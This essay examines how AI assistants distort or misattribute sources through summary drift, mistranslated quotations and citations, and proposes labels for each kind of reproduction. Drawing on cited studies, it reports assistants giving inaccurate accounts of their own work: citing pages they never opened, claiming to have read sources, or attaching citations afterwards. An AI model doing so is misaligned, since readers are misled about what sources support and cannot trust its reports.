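People lose information this way too. In *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019), people who summarised other people's summaries of scientific papers tended to lose the outcomes and conclusions, while less important details became more prominent. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), Mohamed, Geng and colleagues had a small model translate news stories into another language and back up to 100 times. One story was about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs wrote off a passing car. By the tenth round through Thai,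 it was about a fined bus. By the hundredth, it was about a small car receiving compensation for a collision with a rock and an explosion. Stories translated through French changed much less.

Medical hedges can disappear within a few rounds of paraphrasing. When Belem and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrase radiology sentences repeatedly, 20 per cent sounded more certain than the original after one round and 40 per cent after five. If each round had strengthened 20 per cent of the unchanged sentences, the figure would have reached 67 per cent, so some sentences seem less likely to change than others. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round.

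Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tracked a hedged statement through a simulated company. A finance manager says in a meeting that he is personally inclined to support an 18 per cent discount, but the pricing committee has not approved it. AI agents then summarise the meeting, update the customer database, write a sales forecast and email the customer.

Only 3 of 146 first summaries misstated whether the committee had approved the discount, but 137 misstated how tentative the support was. The next agent had to fill in a status field in the database, often without being told that the support was tentative, and 43 of 150 entries got the decision wrong. In 38 of 150 runs, the final email misinformed the customer about whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval. Later steps caught many other mistakes before they reached the customer. Scoring only whether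 the first summary reported the decision correctly would have missed almost all of this problem.

The best remedy for drift is to return to the source. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) had AI agents play small games with hidden rules. Each agent played one round and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. After eight rounds, these agents had learned about as much as a single agent with its full history had learned after four.

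Liu then let each note's writer read the full record of every earlier round, while the next player still received only 300 characters. This recovered 70 to 82 per cent of the loss in the games where it was largest. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the notes contained 47 per cent of the game's rules instead of 24. Telling the writers to record evidence or revise the previous note made little difference. The loss may be smaller for ordinary documents such as leases, which state their rules outright, because players had to discover the game's rules over several rounds. Even so, an assistant that has to update a summary should rewrite it from the documents if it still has them.

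### Marks for paraphrases and summaries

Quotation marks set off a source's exact words, but no punctuation mark identifies a paraphrase, so the assistant has to say whose claim it is passing on. Copilot told one user that the United States was imposing tariffs equivalent to those of its trading partners. According to Radio-Canada's evaluator, this was the White House's explanation, and several economists had disputed it. Adding "according to the White House" would have made the sentence faithful.

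The assistant also has to name the right person. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis linking climate change to the risk of fires around Los Angeles, but ZDF had only reported a claim by Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. A longer summary needs a new attribution whenever the speaker changes. Perplexity's answer about Ukraine and NATO mixed claims from opposing sides of the war without making clear which side held which.

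An assistant should also disclose how much of the source it read. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly articles in eight journals expressed their main result. In six, the claims were weaker in the discussion than in the abstract or the conclusion. An assistant can therefore summarise an abstract faithfully and still overstate what the article claims in its discussion. The evidence is limited because one model made all the ratings and one publisher owns all eight journals, but the disclosure can be as short as "I've read only the abstract."

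A summary can't list everything it omits, but it can mention the kinds of detail that might change what the reader does, such as side effects, exceptions or a dissenting opinion. Spitale and Germani want AI tools to report how easily readers can recover the missing context, because people save summaries and later use them for other purposes. A note such as "I focused on the notice period and skipped the rules on repairs" would warn a tenant who returns to the summary when the boiler breaks.

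The source's hedges need the most care because readers may confuse them with the assistant's own doubts. "The radiologist thinks that lung disease may explain the space" conveys the radiologist's doubt about the patient, whereas "The radiologist may have mentioned lung disease" conveys the assistant's doubt about the report. If the exact strength of a hedge matters, the assistant can quote the hedge and paraphrase the rest.

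A summary of the dulaglutide trial could combine these marks:

> I've read only the abstract's conclusion. The researchers report that weekly dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but did not change their body mass index. I've left out the doses and the patients' other medicines. The conclusion doesn't mention side effects.

This is longer than Llama's version, but it no longer suggests that the trial established the drug's safety.

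### Labels on automatic summaries

Some products put a general label on every summary. In December 2024 the BBC complained to Apple about an iPhone feature that condensed several notifications into one. A summary of BBC News alerts had falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. It appeared under the BBC's name with a small symbol identifying it as a summary, but readers had to know what the symbol meant.

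In January 2025 Apple promised to make clearer when a notification was a summary. It then suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps and italicised the rest. Later that year it brought news summaries back as an option, with a warning that summarising might change a headline's meaning and that users should verify the information.

The italics and the warning correct the false impression that the BBC wrote the words, but they can't show the reader which passages are wrong. Steven Rosenbaum's disclosure that he had used AI had the same limitation. The italics and the warning also don't show what a summary left out. If they accompanied the sentence "climate change intensified 25 of 219 events", a reader would know that software wrote it, but not that 190 of the events lacked enough data.

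## What should an assistant say about words it has translated?

When Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, spoke about the refugees arriving in 2015, she said, "Wir schaffen das." English-language journalists have quoted her as saying "We can do this", "We can do it" and "We'll manage this". She said none of these, and her sentence has no word for "can". But hardly anyone would call them misquotations, because journalists and scholars routinely put quotation marks around translated words.

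If an assistant also puts translated words in quotation marks, an answer based on both English and German sources may use the marks for a speaker's exact words in one sentence and for the assistant's own wording in the next.

### What style guides require

The Chicago Manual of Style's *Citation, Documentation of Sources*, a page of answers to readers' questions, requires writers to label their translations. An unlabeled translation implies that the English version appeared in the cited book, and makes the book's author responsible for the translator's mistakes. The label should also name the translator, with a phrase such as "translated by the author" or "Smith's translation", but the manual allows one note to cover many quotations.

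APA style, which is common in psychology and the social sciences, instead omits quotation marks around a writer's own translation. Royal Roads University explains in its APA guide that such a translation counts as a paraphrase because it no longer quotes the original text. Someone who copies from a published translation does use quotation marks, because those words appear in the source. Seneca Polytechnic also treats translations made with Google Translate or Microsoft Copilot as paraphrases.

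In its post *How do I quote English-language sources in a foreign-language paper?*, based on the eighth edition of its handbook, the Modern Language Association (MLA) prefers that writers give the original followed by a translation, though they may omit the translation if most of their readers know the language. The *Slavic and East European Journal* also puts the original before the translation in long quotations.

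News agencies care more about how the translation reads. Reuters (2015) tells its reporters to translate quotations idiomatically, without "pedantic literalness", and to match the tone of the original.

Applied to Merkel's sentence, the conventions look like this:

| Convention | Result |
|---|---|
| Usual in news reports | Merkel said, "We can do this." |
| Chicago | Merkel said, "We can do this" (translated by the author). |
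| APA, for the writer's own translation | Merkel said that the country could do this. |
| MLA | Merkel said, "Wir schaffen das" ("We can do this"). |

Chicago and APA draw opposite conclusions from the fact that the English words are not Merkel's. Chicago's label can get lost when someone copies the quotation. APA's version avoids this problem, but readers can't tell from it how closely the translator followed the source. That matters for a contract clause, where a translator tries to account for every word and someone paraphrasing does not.

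The MLA's version is the longest, but it is the only one that lets the reader check the wording. Even a reader who knows no German can search for the three words or show them to someone who does. It seems the best default for an assistant's short quotations.

### How current models mistranslate

Like summaries, translations can leave things out or add them. They can also get a word wrong, and a reader who doesn't know the original language is unlikely to notice. *M²PO* (2025) notes that fluent output often hides invented content and omissions. According to *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026), language models' additions can be only partly detached from the source, which makes them harder to detect than the endless repetitions of older systems.

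*Hy-MT3* (2026), by the Hunyuan Team at the Chinese technology company Tencent, compares the errors made by an older and a newer version of the team's translation model. Both versions translated 5,000 real-world texts, 500 from each of ten domains, including politics, law and medicine, and two other language models marked the errors. The older version left something out or added something in 21.2 per cent of the texts, and the newer one in 5.5 per cent. Mistranslations were more common, at 56.0 per cent for the older version and 31.8 per cent for the newer one.

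Some of the older version's errors would be serious in a quotation. It changed a Chinese statement that 1.4 billion people were moved to say they were "moved to tears". It also added praise to an advertisement for a food supplement, and its version of a headline about a hockey victory left out that the match was a rough exhibition match.

The Tencent team published these error rates only for its own models. But its newer version scored 91.3 overall, close to GPT-6.1 Sol (92.5), Claude Opus 5.5 (92.1) and Gemini 4 Argon (90.3), so those models probably also mistranslate something in a sizeable share of such texts. The small differences between the scores mean little. One of the two judges was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which also got the highest score.

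*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports how human judges scored older models for the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). The test used texts from news, social media and speech that were chosen for their difficulty, along with fiction. For most languages, professional translators marked the errors in each translation and scored it from 0 to 100. The table shows some of the average scores for translations from English.

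| Into | Human translator | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | 87.9 | 85.6 |
| Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 72.2 | 53.0 |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 68.0 | 47.8 |

Different people judged each language, so scores are comparable only within a row. Human translations reached the top group in six of the 15 language pairs that included one. In Icelandic, however, the human translator beat the best model by ten points. Scarce training data doesn't always lead to poor results, as Gemini's score for Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, shows. For Maasai, even the human translation scored only 9.6, which suggests a problem with the test.

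Newer models seem to have closed most of this gap. In the Tencent team's tests of translation to and from English, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.1 on both the better-supported languages and 64 languages with fewer resources. GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly lower on the second group, 93.8 compared with 95.2. But Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model, fell from 84.9 to 59.1 when it answered without reasoning first. Language models judged these translations too, and some models may have seen the texts in training, since they come from a public test set.

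For a few languages, a translated quotation may have no connection with the source. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) examined translations into English from Dinka, spoken in South Sudan, and Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad. In many cases, a model invented its entire output for a set of medical conversations. In others, models translated the sentence and then added to it. An assistant also translates into English when it quotes foreign sources to an English speaker, but Kocmi and colleagues' translators did not judge any language pairs in that direction.

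The number of errors people find also depends on how hard they look. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, had 13 experienced translators re-examine English-to-Russian translations from WMT's 2024 test. The original annotators had spent a median of 34 seconds on each passage and found 0.65 errors on average. The experts spent more than six minutes and found 4.66. Another group used the original method but spent about two and a half minutes and found 3.34, so most of the difference came from who the annotators were and how long they spent, rather than the method. A user who skims a translated quotation will probably miss most of its errors.

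Popov and colleagues also concluded that the best systems' translations may now be more accurate than human ones while still reading less naturally. There is less evidence about tone. When a user asked the older Tencent model for a colloquial translation, it produced a formal one. For 2026, WMT considered testing whether systems can keep spellings like "yuhuuuuuu" and punctuation like "WHAT?!?!" when a user wants them. If an assistant quotes a translation that removes these features, the facts may be the same, but an excited speaker will sound calm.

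### A speech that goes into German and back

In his farewell address in January 1961, President Dwight Eisenhower said:

> Disarmament, with mutual honor and confidence, is a continuing imperative.

Suppose that a German newspaper translates this as *Abrüstung in gegenseitiger Achtung und gegenseitigem Vertrauen bleibt eine Notwendigkeit.* A user uploads the article and asks an assistant, in English, what Eisenhower said about disarmament. The assistant answers:

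> Eisenhower said, "Disarmament, in mutual respect and trust, remains a necessity."

The quotation marks are wrong, because only four of Eisenhower's ten words remain: "disarmament", "mutual", "and" and "a". The meaning is fairly well preserved. "Necessity" is a little weaker than "imperative", but a reader would still learn that Eisenhower thought disarmament had to continue and required good faith on both sides. Without the quotation marks, the sentence would be a reasonable report of his view.

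Nobody in this chain made a clear mistake. *Vertrauen* is a normal translation of "confidence", and "trust" is a normal translation of *Vertrauen*. But the German word covers both English ones, so the article no longer shows which one Eisenhower used. His wording was also lost when "is a continuing" became *bleibt*, which means "remains". Even a better translator could recover the original wording from the German only by luck or by knowing the speech.

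A string match between the quotation and the speech fails at the second word, and it would also fail for an invented sentence. Matching the quotation against the German article fails too, because the languages differ.

A two-step check is more useful. Software can confirm that the German sentence occurs in the article, and then a person or a language model can judge the translation. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that on some tasks, language models agree with human annotators as well as the annotators agree with each other, though this is a modest standard. In *Hy-MT3*, automatic judges and ten annotators who had or were studying for English degrees rated competing translations of the same texts. The annotators' preferences matched those of translation experts on 54.7 per cent of pairs on average, and the automatic judges' preferences matched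 on 59.9 per cent.

Reuters warns its reporters to be wary of translating quotations back into their original language, for example when they report in French on an interview that a French politician gave to an American newspaper.

An assistant translating from German might also turn indirect speech into a quotation. The newspaper might have written *Abrüstung bleibe eine Notwendigkeit*, with *bleibe* in place of *bleibt*. This verb form shows German readers that the claim is Eisenhower's, although the wording may be the newspaper's. English verbs have no such form, so the assistant might add quotation marks to show whose claim it is. It could instead write "Eisenhower said that disarmament remained a necessity."

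### Don't readers know this already?

One could object that readers of foreign news know that quotes are often translated. Anyone who sees Merkel quoted in English can guess that she spoke German, and labeling every sentence in an article about German politics would be tiresome.

This is a fair point about Merkel, but the guess works only if readers know which language the speaker used. Justin Trudeau made public statements in both English and French, so an English quotation from him could be exact or translated. The convention is misleading in Eisenhower's case because readers know that he spoke English and will conclude that the English words in quotation marks are his.

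Readers who do recognise a translation still can't tell who made it. An editor who knows both languages may have checked a newspaper's translation, while an assistant may have produced its own seconds ago. For a well-known foreign speaker, though, the label can be as short as "Speaking in German, Merkel said", and Chicago allows a single note to cover a long answer.

### Marks for translated quotations

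What an assistant should write depends on the text it has seen.

If it has the original, it should quote the original and add a translation:

> Merkel said, "Wir schaffen das" ("We can do this", machine translation).

"My translation" would also be accurate in a conversation, but a student who pasted the answer into an essay would be claiming the translation as their own. If a passage is several paragraphs long, and so too long to print twice, the assistant can give only the translation, label it, link to the original and keep the most important phrases in both languages. With a language such as Kanuri, it should give only the gist and recommend a human translator.

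If the assistant has someone else's translation, it should copy it exactly, put it in quotation marks and name the translator. When quoting Ada Lovelace's English version of Menabrea's article, it should add "in Lovelace's translation". A string match against her text can confirm the wording, but not that Menabrea meant the same thing. If a news article quotes a foreign speaker in English without naming a translator, "as quoted in English by the BBC" is enough. An assistant that translates Lovelace's version into Spanish should mention both translations, because either could have introduced an error.

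If the assistant has only a report in another language, it should look for the original. The text of Eisenhower's address is online, so an assistant with web access can replace its translation with his actual sentence. If it can't find the original, it should leave out the quotation marks:

> According to a German newspaper, Eisenhower said that disarmament, in mutual respect and trust, remained a necessity. He was speaking English, but I've seen only the German version, so his wording will have been different.

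If the assistant remembers Eisenhower's English sentence from its training, it should label it "from memory" until it has checked the speech.

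## What does a citation tell the reader about fidelity?

A citation can help a reader check a quotation, a paraphrase or a translation, but readers can easily infer too much from it. Someone who sees a link after a sentence may assume that the source exists, that the assistant read it, that it supports the sentence and, if there are quotation marks, that the words are the source's own. Even if the source exists, the other assumptions may be false.

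*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) gives an example from an audit of AI agents that research medical questions. When asked about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines, an agent answered that "vaccine efficacy remained ~91% against symptomatic COVID-19" and cited a record in PubMed, a database of medical papers. The record is real, but it is for an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The study doesn't support the claim, and the agent can't have found the figure there, whether or not it opened the study. Quotation marks around the sentence would also have been false.

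The figure was roughly right and the agent named the correct trial, but the citation was wrong. A reader who only checked that the link worked would not have noticed the error.

A source can also support a claim and still be unsuitable. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, discusses whether a source is adequate for the user's situation as well as whether it exists and supports the claim. For example, a trial in adults may be little use to a parent asking about a child.

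### Does the source exist?

Models invent citations most often when they answer from memory. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models from 2024 and 2025 for references in 40 fields of computer science. They extracted 331,809 citations, searched for each title in databases and on the web, and found no close match for 50.29 per cent. The rate was 14 per cent for DeepSeek V3.1, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, 51 per cent for GPT-5 and 95 per cent for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B.

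The prompt probably raised these rates. It required exactly 10, 20 or 30 references and did not allow an empty list, so a model that could correctly cite only six suitable papers when 10 were required had to invent four or break the instructions.

Half of the runs had web search and step-by-step reasoning switched on, and the average rate was slightly higher with them (54.8 per cent) than without (52.7). This doesn't show that search is useless, because Xu and colleagues reached the models through a third-party service and warn that its settings may not have activated the companies' own search tools. The headline figure of 50 per cent is therefore a better guide to citing from memory than to citing with search.

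As with quotations from memory, models cite a paper more reliably when it is well known. They repeatedly gave correct citations for papers such as "U-Net", while the share of invented citations rose from 28 per cent for papers supposedly published in 2000 to 99 per cent for 2025.

Assistants that do search invent far fewer sources. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They also put 1,000 of the users' prompts to newer models from the same companies. In both settings, only 1 to 2 per cent of the cited links were made up. Jeong found a rate of 0.7 per cent among 4,863 citations from three open models with access to medical databases. But about 15 per cent of the citations from one of them, GLM-5.1, didn't exist, mostly because it made up registration numbers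 for clinical trials.

A check for whether a cited work exists can raise false alarms or miss errors. Jeong's first count of invented citations was more than ten times too high because it included lookups that failed only when the database was limiting requests. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) shows a reference that gives a real paper's title but the wrong year and lists three people who didn't write it as authors. Xu and colleagues checked by searching for the title alone, which would accept this reference.

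An invented citation can also include a working link. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classified 100 invented citations that a detection company had found in papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. About a third had a working identifier that led to a different paper.

### Invented citations in published papers

Two large surveys have looked for invented citations in the scientific literature. One, *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), published in *The Lancet*, audited about 2.5 million biomedical papers. The researchers checked 97.1 million references that had an identifier, looking for those whose identifier led to a different work and whose title they could find nowhere else. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026).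 One paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, and one in 458 did in 2025. In the first seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) statistically analysed 111 million references from four archives. Even before ChatGPT, some references could not be matched because of typing errors or gaps in the databases. Zhao and colleagues used that earlier rate as a baseline and counted only the excess as AI inventions. By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.39 per cent of references on arXiv, which hosts preprints in physics, mathematics and computing, and 1.91 per cent on SSRN, which hosts working papers in law and the social sciences. Assuming the trend continued to December, the researchers estimated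 146,932 invented citations for 2025.

Both surveys show that the problem is growing, but their figures for its size differ greatly. Both cover PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references there for August 2025, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in just over three years.

The methods explain at least part of this. The *Lancet* audit excluded references without identifiers, and Practical Neurology notes that the audit's validation didn't measure how many fabrications it missed, so the audit's count is best treated as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues think their estimate is also too low, but they can't identify which individual references are invented. Their estimate would be too high if authors had also started citing more sources that the databases don't list.

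Neither survey shows that AI wrote a particular reference. Topaz and colleagues also mention deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake research. Ordinary copying spreads errors too. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for a paper called "AugMix" in 16 conference papers, and the "cite" button on a popular review site may have supplied that title.

### Why the rates can't be compared

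It would be wrong to conclude from these figures that half of AI citations are fake but scientists catch nearly all of them. The studies count different things:

| Study | Counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, models | Citations with no matching title | 331,809 citations that models wrote on request | 50.29% |
| Xu and colleagues, papers | Papers with an invalid reference | 56,381 conference papers, 2020–2025 | 1.07% |
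| Xu and colleagues, references | Invalid references | 2.2 million references in those papers | 0.03% |
| Topaz and colleagues | Papers with a fabricated reference | Biomedical papers, early 2026 | 0.36% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Excess unmatched references | References on arXiv, August 2025 | 0.39% |

The same errors affect 0.03 per cent of references but 1.07 per cent of papers, because each paper has about 39 references and is counted if even one is bad.

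The rate for models differs from the others in a more important way. Models wrote every citation in that test, whereas people chose most of the references in published papers and had a chance to remove bad ones. If AI were the only cause of invented references, their share of all published references would be

*a* × *g* × *s*

where *a* is the share of references that AI suggested, *g* is the share of those suggestions that don't exist and *s* is the share of the non-existent ones that nobody catches. Suppose that *g* is 0.5. Xu and colleagues' rate of 0.03 per cent would then fit a world in which AI suggested 1 per cent of references and people missed about 7 per cent of the inventions. It would fit equally well if AI suggested 0.1 per cent and people missed two-thirds. Nobody has measured *a* or *s* for these papers, so the published rate can't tell us how often models invent citations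 or how carefully authors check them.

Some evidence suggests that later checks miss many invented references. Zhao and colleagues looked at the journal versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had contained unmatched references, and estimated that 85.3 per cent of the invented references were still there.

### Did the assistant read it?

An assistant can cite a real page it has never opened. Amani and colleagues found that up to about 5 per cent of cited links were not in the search results, so the models had apparently supplied them from memory. These links tended to lead to popular websites, whose addresses are easier to get right.

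Even when a cited link came from the search results, the assistant may have seen only its title and a short excerpt. ChatGPT's searches returned an average of 43 links per prompt, and it cited about four. An assistant may also use a page without citing it. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14 and 53 per cent of claims matched only pages that the search had returned but the assistant had not cited. The list of sources under an answer is therefore not a reliable record of what the assistant used.

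"Reading" is even harder to define when several agents share the work. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines a research system in which the writing agent receives a plan, one-page notes from other agents and a list of links that they have verified. In its instructions to human checkers, the paper warns that a sentence in the report may be based only on a title in that list. Another agent may have read the page, but the agent that wrote and cited the sentence did not. Any error in the notes then appears in the report with a link to a source that does not contain it.

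Researchers, too, sometimes cite papers they haven't read in full. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 13 of 75 researchers who used AI tools admitted doing this with a paper that AI had suggested.

A model's statement that it has read a page is weak evidence that it did, because the model could produce the same sentence without opening anything. The software that fetches pages can keep a more reliable record. It could mark each citation as "opened", "excerpt only" or "not retrieved", although "opened" would not mean that the answer came from that page.

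### Does it support the claim?

Web search largely stopped models from inventing links, but at first it did less to ensure that the cited sources supported their statements. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), an early evaluation, found that models without web access gave working links only 40 to 70 per cent of the time. GPT-4 with search invented no links, but nearly half of its answers still contained a statement that its sources didn't support.

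In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, 50 to 90 per cent of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with search, about 30 per cent of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement. If unsupported statements were scattered at random, about half of two-statement answers and two-thirds of three-statement answers would contain at least one. Unless the answers were very short, the unsupported statements must therefore have clustered, with several in some answers and none in others.

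Newer assistants still have this problem. In Amani and colleagues' study, the citation directly after a claim supported it in only 30 to 46 per cent of cases. Some of the remaining claims were supported by a citation elsewhere in the answer, and at least 15 to 20 per cent had no support in any page the search returned. Not every claim needs a citation, so these figures overstate the failures. However, unsupported claims also scored lower for accuracy. On ChatGPT they averaged 2.84 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by their own citation.

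Jeong had an AI judge check each citation against the paper's title and abstract. Of 4,649 citations to real papers, 37.4 per cent fully supported the claim, 46.7 per cent partly supported it and 15.9 per cent didn't support it at all. A second AI judge found no support in 10.6 per cent. Abstracts leave out details, which may explain some of the partial support, but checking the full text of 149 papers didn't lower the share with no support. No medical experts have checked the judgments, and people without medical training who looked at a sample flagged fewer errors.

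Jeong also had an AI model write reference answers for the test. Nearly all the papers cited in those answers existed, but about 74 per cent didn't support the claims they were cited for. Anyone who used the answers to grade other models would have rewarded bad citations.

Research agents, which search for longer and write reports, vary widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a test in which the cited page supported the claim for 78 per cent of citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94 per cent from Claude with search. In another test, on 100 tasks based on real requests to Perplexity, the best system scored only 65 per cent for citation quality. The tests used different tasks and scoring rules, so the lower score doesn't mean that any system got worse.

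Good citations can also disappear when an agent revises its work. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agent lost an average of 7.0 supported claims and 11.2 citations when it revised a report. Someone who checked the first draft's citations would have to check them again after the revision, much as Steven Rosenbaum needed to recheck his quotations after AI edited them.

### Citations added afterwards

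Some systems write the answer first and look for sources later. Software splits the answer into sentences, compares each one with the available documents and attaches the most similar passage. The citation may be correct even though the answer didn't come from the cited passage.

Suppose a tenant asks how much notice their lease requires. The assistant answers two months because that is common, without opening the lease. The software then finds a clause that requires two months' notice and links to it. The citation supports the answer, but the tenant can't tell from it that the assistant guessed.

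If the lease required three months, an assistant that had read it would say three, while one that guessed would still say two. The software might link the wrong answer to the three-month clause anyway, because the sentences differ by only one word.

If the citation is correct, it hardly matters to someone who only wants to verify one fact whether the assistant found the source before or after answering. A historian who remembers a date and then looks up a reference for it has done nothing wrong. But software that searches for a passage resembling the answer will probably miss an exception elsewhere in the document. The order also affects what the assistant can honestly say. "According to your lease" implies that the answer came from the lease, whereas "Clause 9 of your lease also says this" means only that the two agree.

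Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) tested a system of this kind in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*. Of their methods, it was the best at finding the right document on two of three question sets, but its passages were the least similar in meaning to the claims they accompanied. Similarity is only a rough sign of support, though, as the lease with three months' notice shows.

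They also tried a different repair. The model quoted a passage as it wrote, and software then replaced any inexact quotation with the closest passage in the cited document, if the two shared at least 70 per cent of their distinct words. Turing's version of Ada Lovelace's sentence has nine of the original's ten distinct words, so this method would restore the missing "whatever". It corrects the quotation but not the claim beside it, which the model may have based on the wrong wording.

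### A document, a passage or a sentence

A citation to a whole book is hard to prove wrong, because the reader would have to search the entire book to show it doesn't support the claim. At 250 words a minute, a 6,000-word article takes 24 minutes to read, while a 25-word sentence takes six seconds. Readers rarely open sources, but a link to the exact passage makes them much more likely to check.

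It is also harder for a model to get right. Yeginbergen and colleagues asked two small open models to follow each claim with the name of a document and a verbatim passage from it. They scored both parts against reference answers with a measure called F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of cited items that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of correct items that the model cited:

F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

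A model that cites two of five relevant documents and nothing else has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.4, which gives an F1 of 0.57, or 57 on the scale below.

| Questions | Qwen3-8B: document | Qwen3-8B: passage | Gemma 3 12B: document | Gemma 3 12B: passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (ASQA) | 33.9 | 12.8 | 18.2 | 12.4 |
| Biomedical (BioASQ) | 58.1 | 6.2 | 36.6 | 28.8 |
| 32 fields (ExpertQA) | 56.4 | 5.6 | 42.2 | 16.0 |

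Both models did better at naming the document than at finding the passage, sometimes by a factor of ten. They also tended to cite the documents that came first. Each biomedical question came with five documents, but 81.8 per cent of the citations pointed to the first two.

The passage scores understate how well the models choose supporting passages, because a model loses points for choosing a different passage from the one in the reference answer, even if both support the claim. When Yeginbergen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge directly whether the passages supported the claims, the average scores were high. Larger models would probably do better, since most of the larger models that Zhang and colleagues tested on medical guidelines copied passages almost perfectly.

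Whether a claim counts as "supported" also depends on how much of the source it is checked against. In the guideline test, the same answers from Claude Opus 5 did far better when a second search could draw on the rest of the text than when only its short quotations counted. Studies that check support against different amounts of text, such as an abstract, a web page or a single sentence, therefore can't be ranked by their percentages.

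The smallest unit isn't always the best one for the reader. If one sentence of a lease allows two months' notice and the next excludes the first year, a link to the first sentence alone would support a misleading answer. A good compromise is to highlight the sentence and show the paragraph around it. In a plain text answer, the assistant can name the place and say how much it read:

> You can leave on two months' notice, but not during the first year (clause 9). I've read the whole lease, and no other clause mentions notice.

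If an assistant cites clause 9 of a lease, the tenant can check the answer against the clause in a minute. The citation doesn't mean the assistant used the lease's exact words, so a tenant who needs them for a letter to the landlord can ask the assistant to quote the clause.

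## When should an assistant say which kind it is giving?

A tenant who has lived in her flat for eleven months wants to move out two months from now. Her lease says, "The tenant may end the lease on two months' notice, but not during the first year." This could mean that she can't give notice until the first year is over, or only that the lease can't end during the first year, in which case she can give notice today. If an assistant tells her only the first reading, it settles a question that the lease leaves open. She needs the exact wording, and she needs to know whether the assistant is quoting or paraphrasing.

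A neighbour who has rented under the same lease for five years loses nothing by reading the paraphrase. The assistant may therefore need to label the same sentence as a paraphrase for one reader but not for another.

### What makes a mark worthwhile

An assistant should first ask whether anything depends on the wording. In contracts and statutes, single words such as "may" and "shall" have consequences. Believers and scholars interpret individual words of scripture, and many know the passages by heart. A politician has to answer for the words that a newspaper puts in quotation marks. Wording also matters in more ordinary text, such as an error message that someone pastes into a search box.

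Saying which kind it is matters more when the answer will be reused. Someone who asks out of curiosity will soon forget the wording, but a student who pastes the answer into an essay passes it to readers who never saw the conversation. It also matters more when the reader can't check the source. The tenant can open her lease, but someone asking about a speech in a language they can't read depends entirely on the assistant. It matters less when a misreading would do little harm, such as when a reader takes a paraphrase of a film review for the critic's own words.

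One can combine these considerations in a rough rule. A mark is worth including if

m × u × h × r > t

where *m* is the chance that the reader would otherwise mistake the kind of reproduction, *u* is the chance that nobody catches the mistake in time, *h* is the harm it would then do, *r* is the chance that the reader notices the mark and heeds it, and *t* is the cost of reading it. Suppose the tenant has a one in five chance of taking a paraphrased clause for the lease's wording, nobody would catch this half the time, the average cost would be £400, and she would heed a label half the time. The label is then worth £20, a good return on reading two or three words. For the film review, *h* is close to zero and the label would waste her time.

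An assistant seldom knows the numbers needed for this calculation. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use". The assistant therefore needs defaults that do little damage when it guesses wrong about the reader.

### Defaults

Readers assume that words not marked as a quotation are the assistant's own. This is true of a paraphrase, so the assistant only has to say whose claim it is. Readers expect words in quotation marks to be exact, so the assistant should use the marks only for exact words. It should do this even when the stakes seem low, because it can't know which quotation someone will copy into a letter.

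| Kind | Default | Say more when |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim quotation | Quotation marks and the source | The assistant has cut or changed something |
| Paraphrase | The source, without quotation marks | The reader asked for the wording |
| Summary | The source and, if the assistant read only part, which part | Something omitted could change what the reader does |
| Translation | The original with a translation, or a label | Someone else will read or quote it |
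| Reconstruction | "From memory", without quotation marks | An error could do serious harm; then look the text up or leave it out |

The wording of a question also suggests whether the user expects an exact quotation. A paraphrase is enough to answer "Can I leave early?" But a user who asks "What does clause 9 say?" seems to want the text, so the assistant should either quote the clause or mark its paraphrase with a word such as "roughly".

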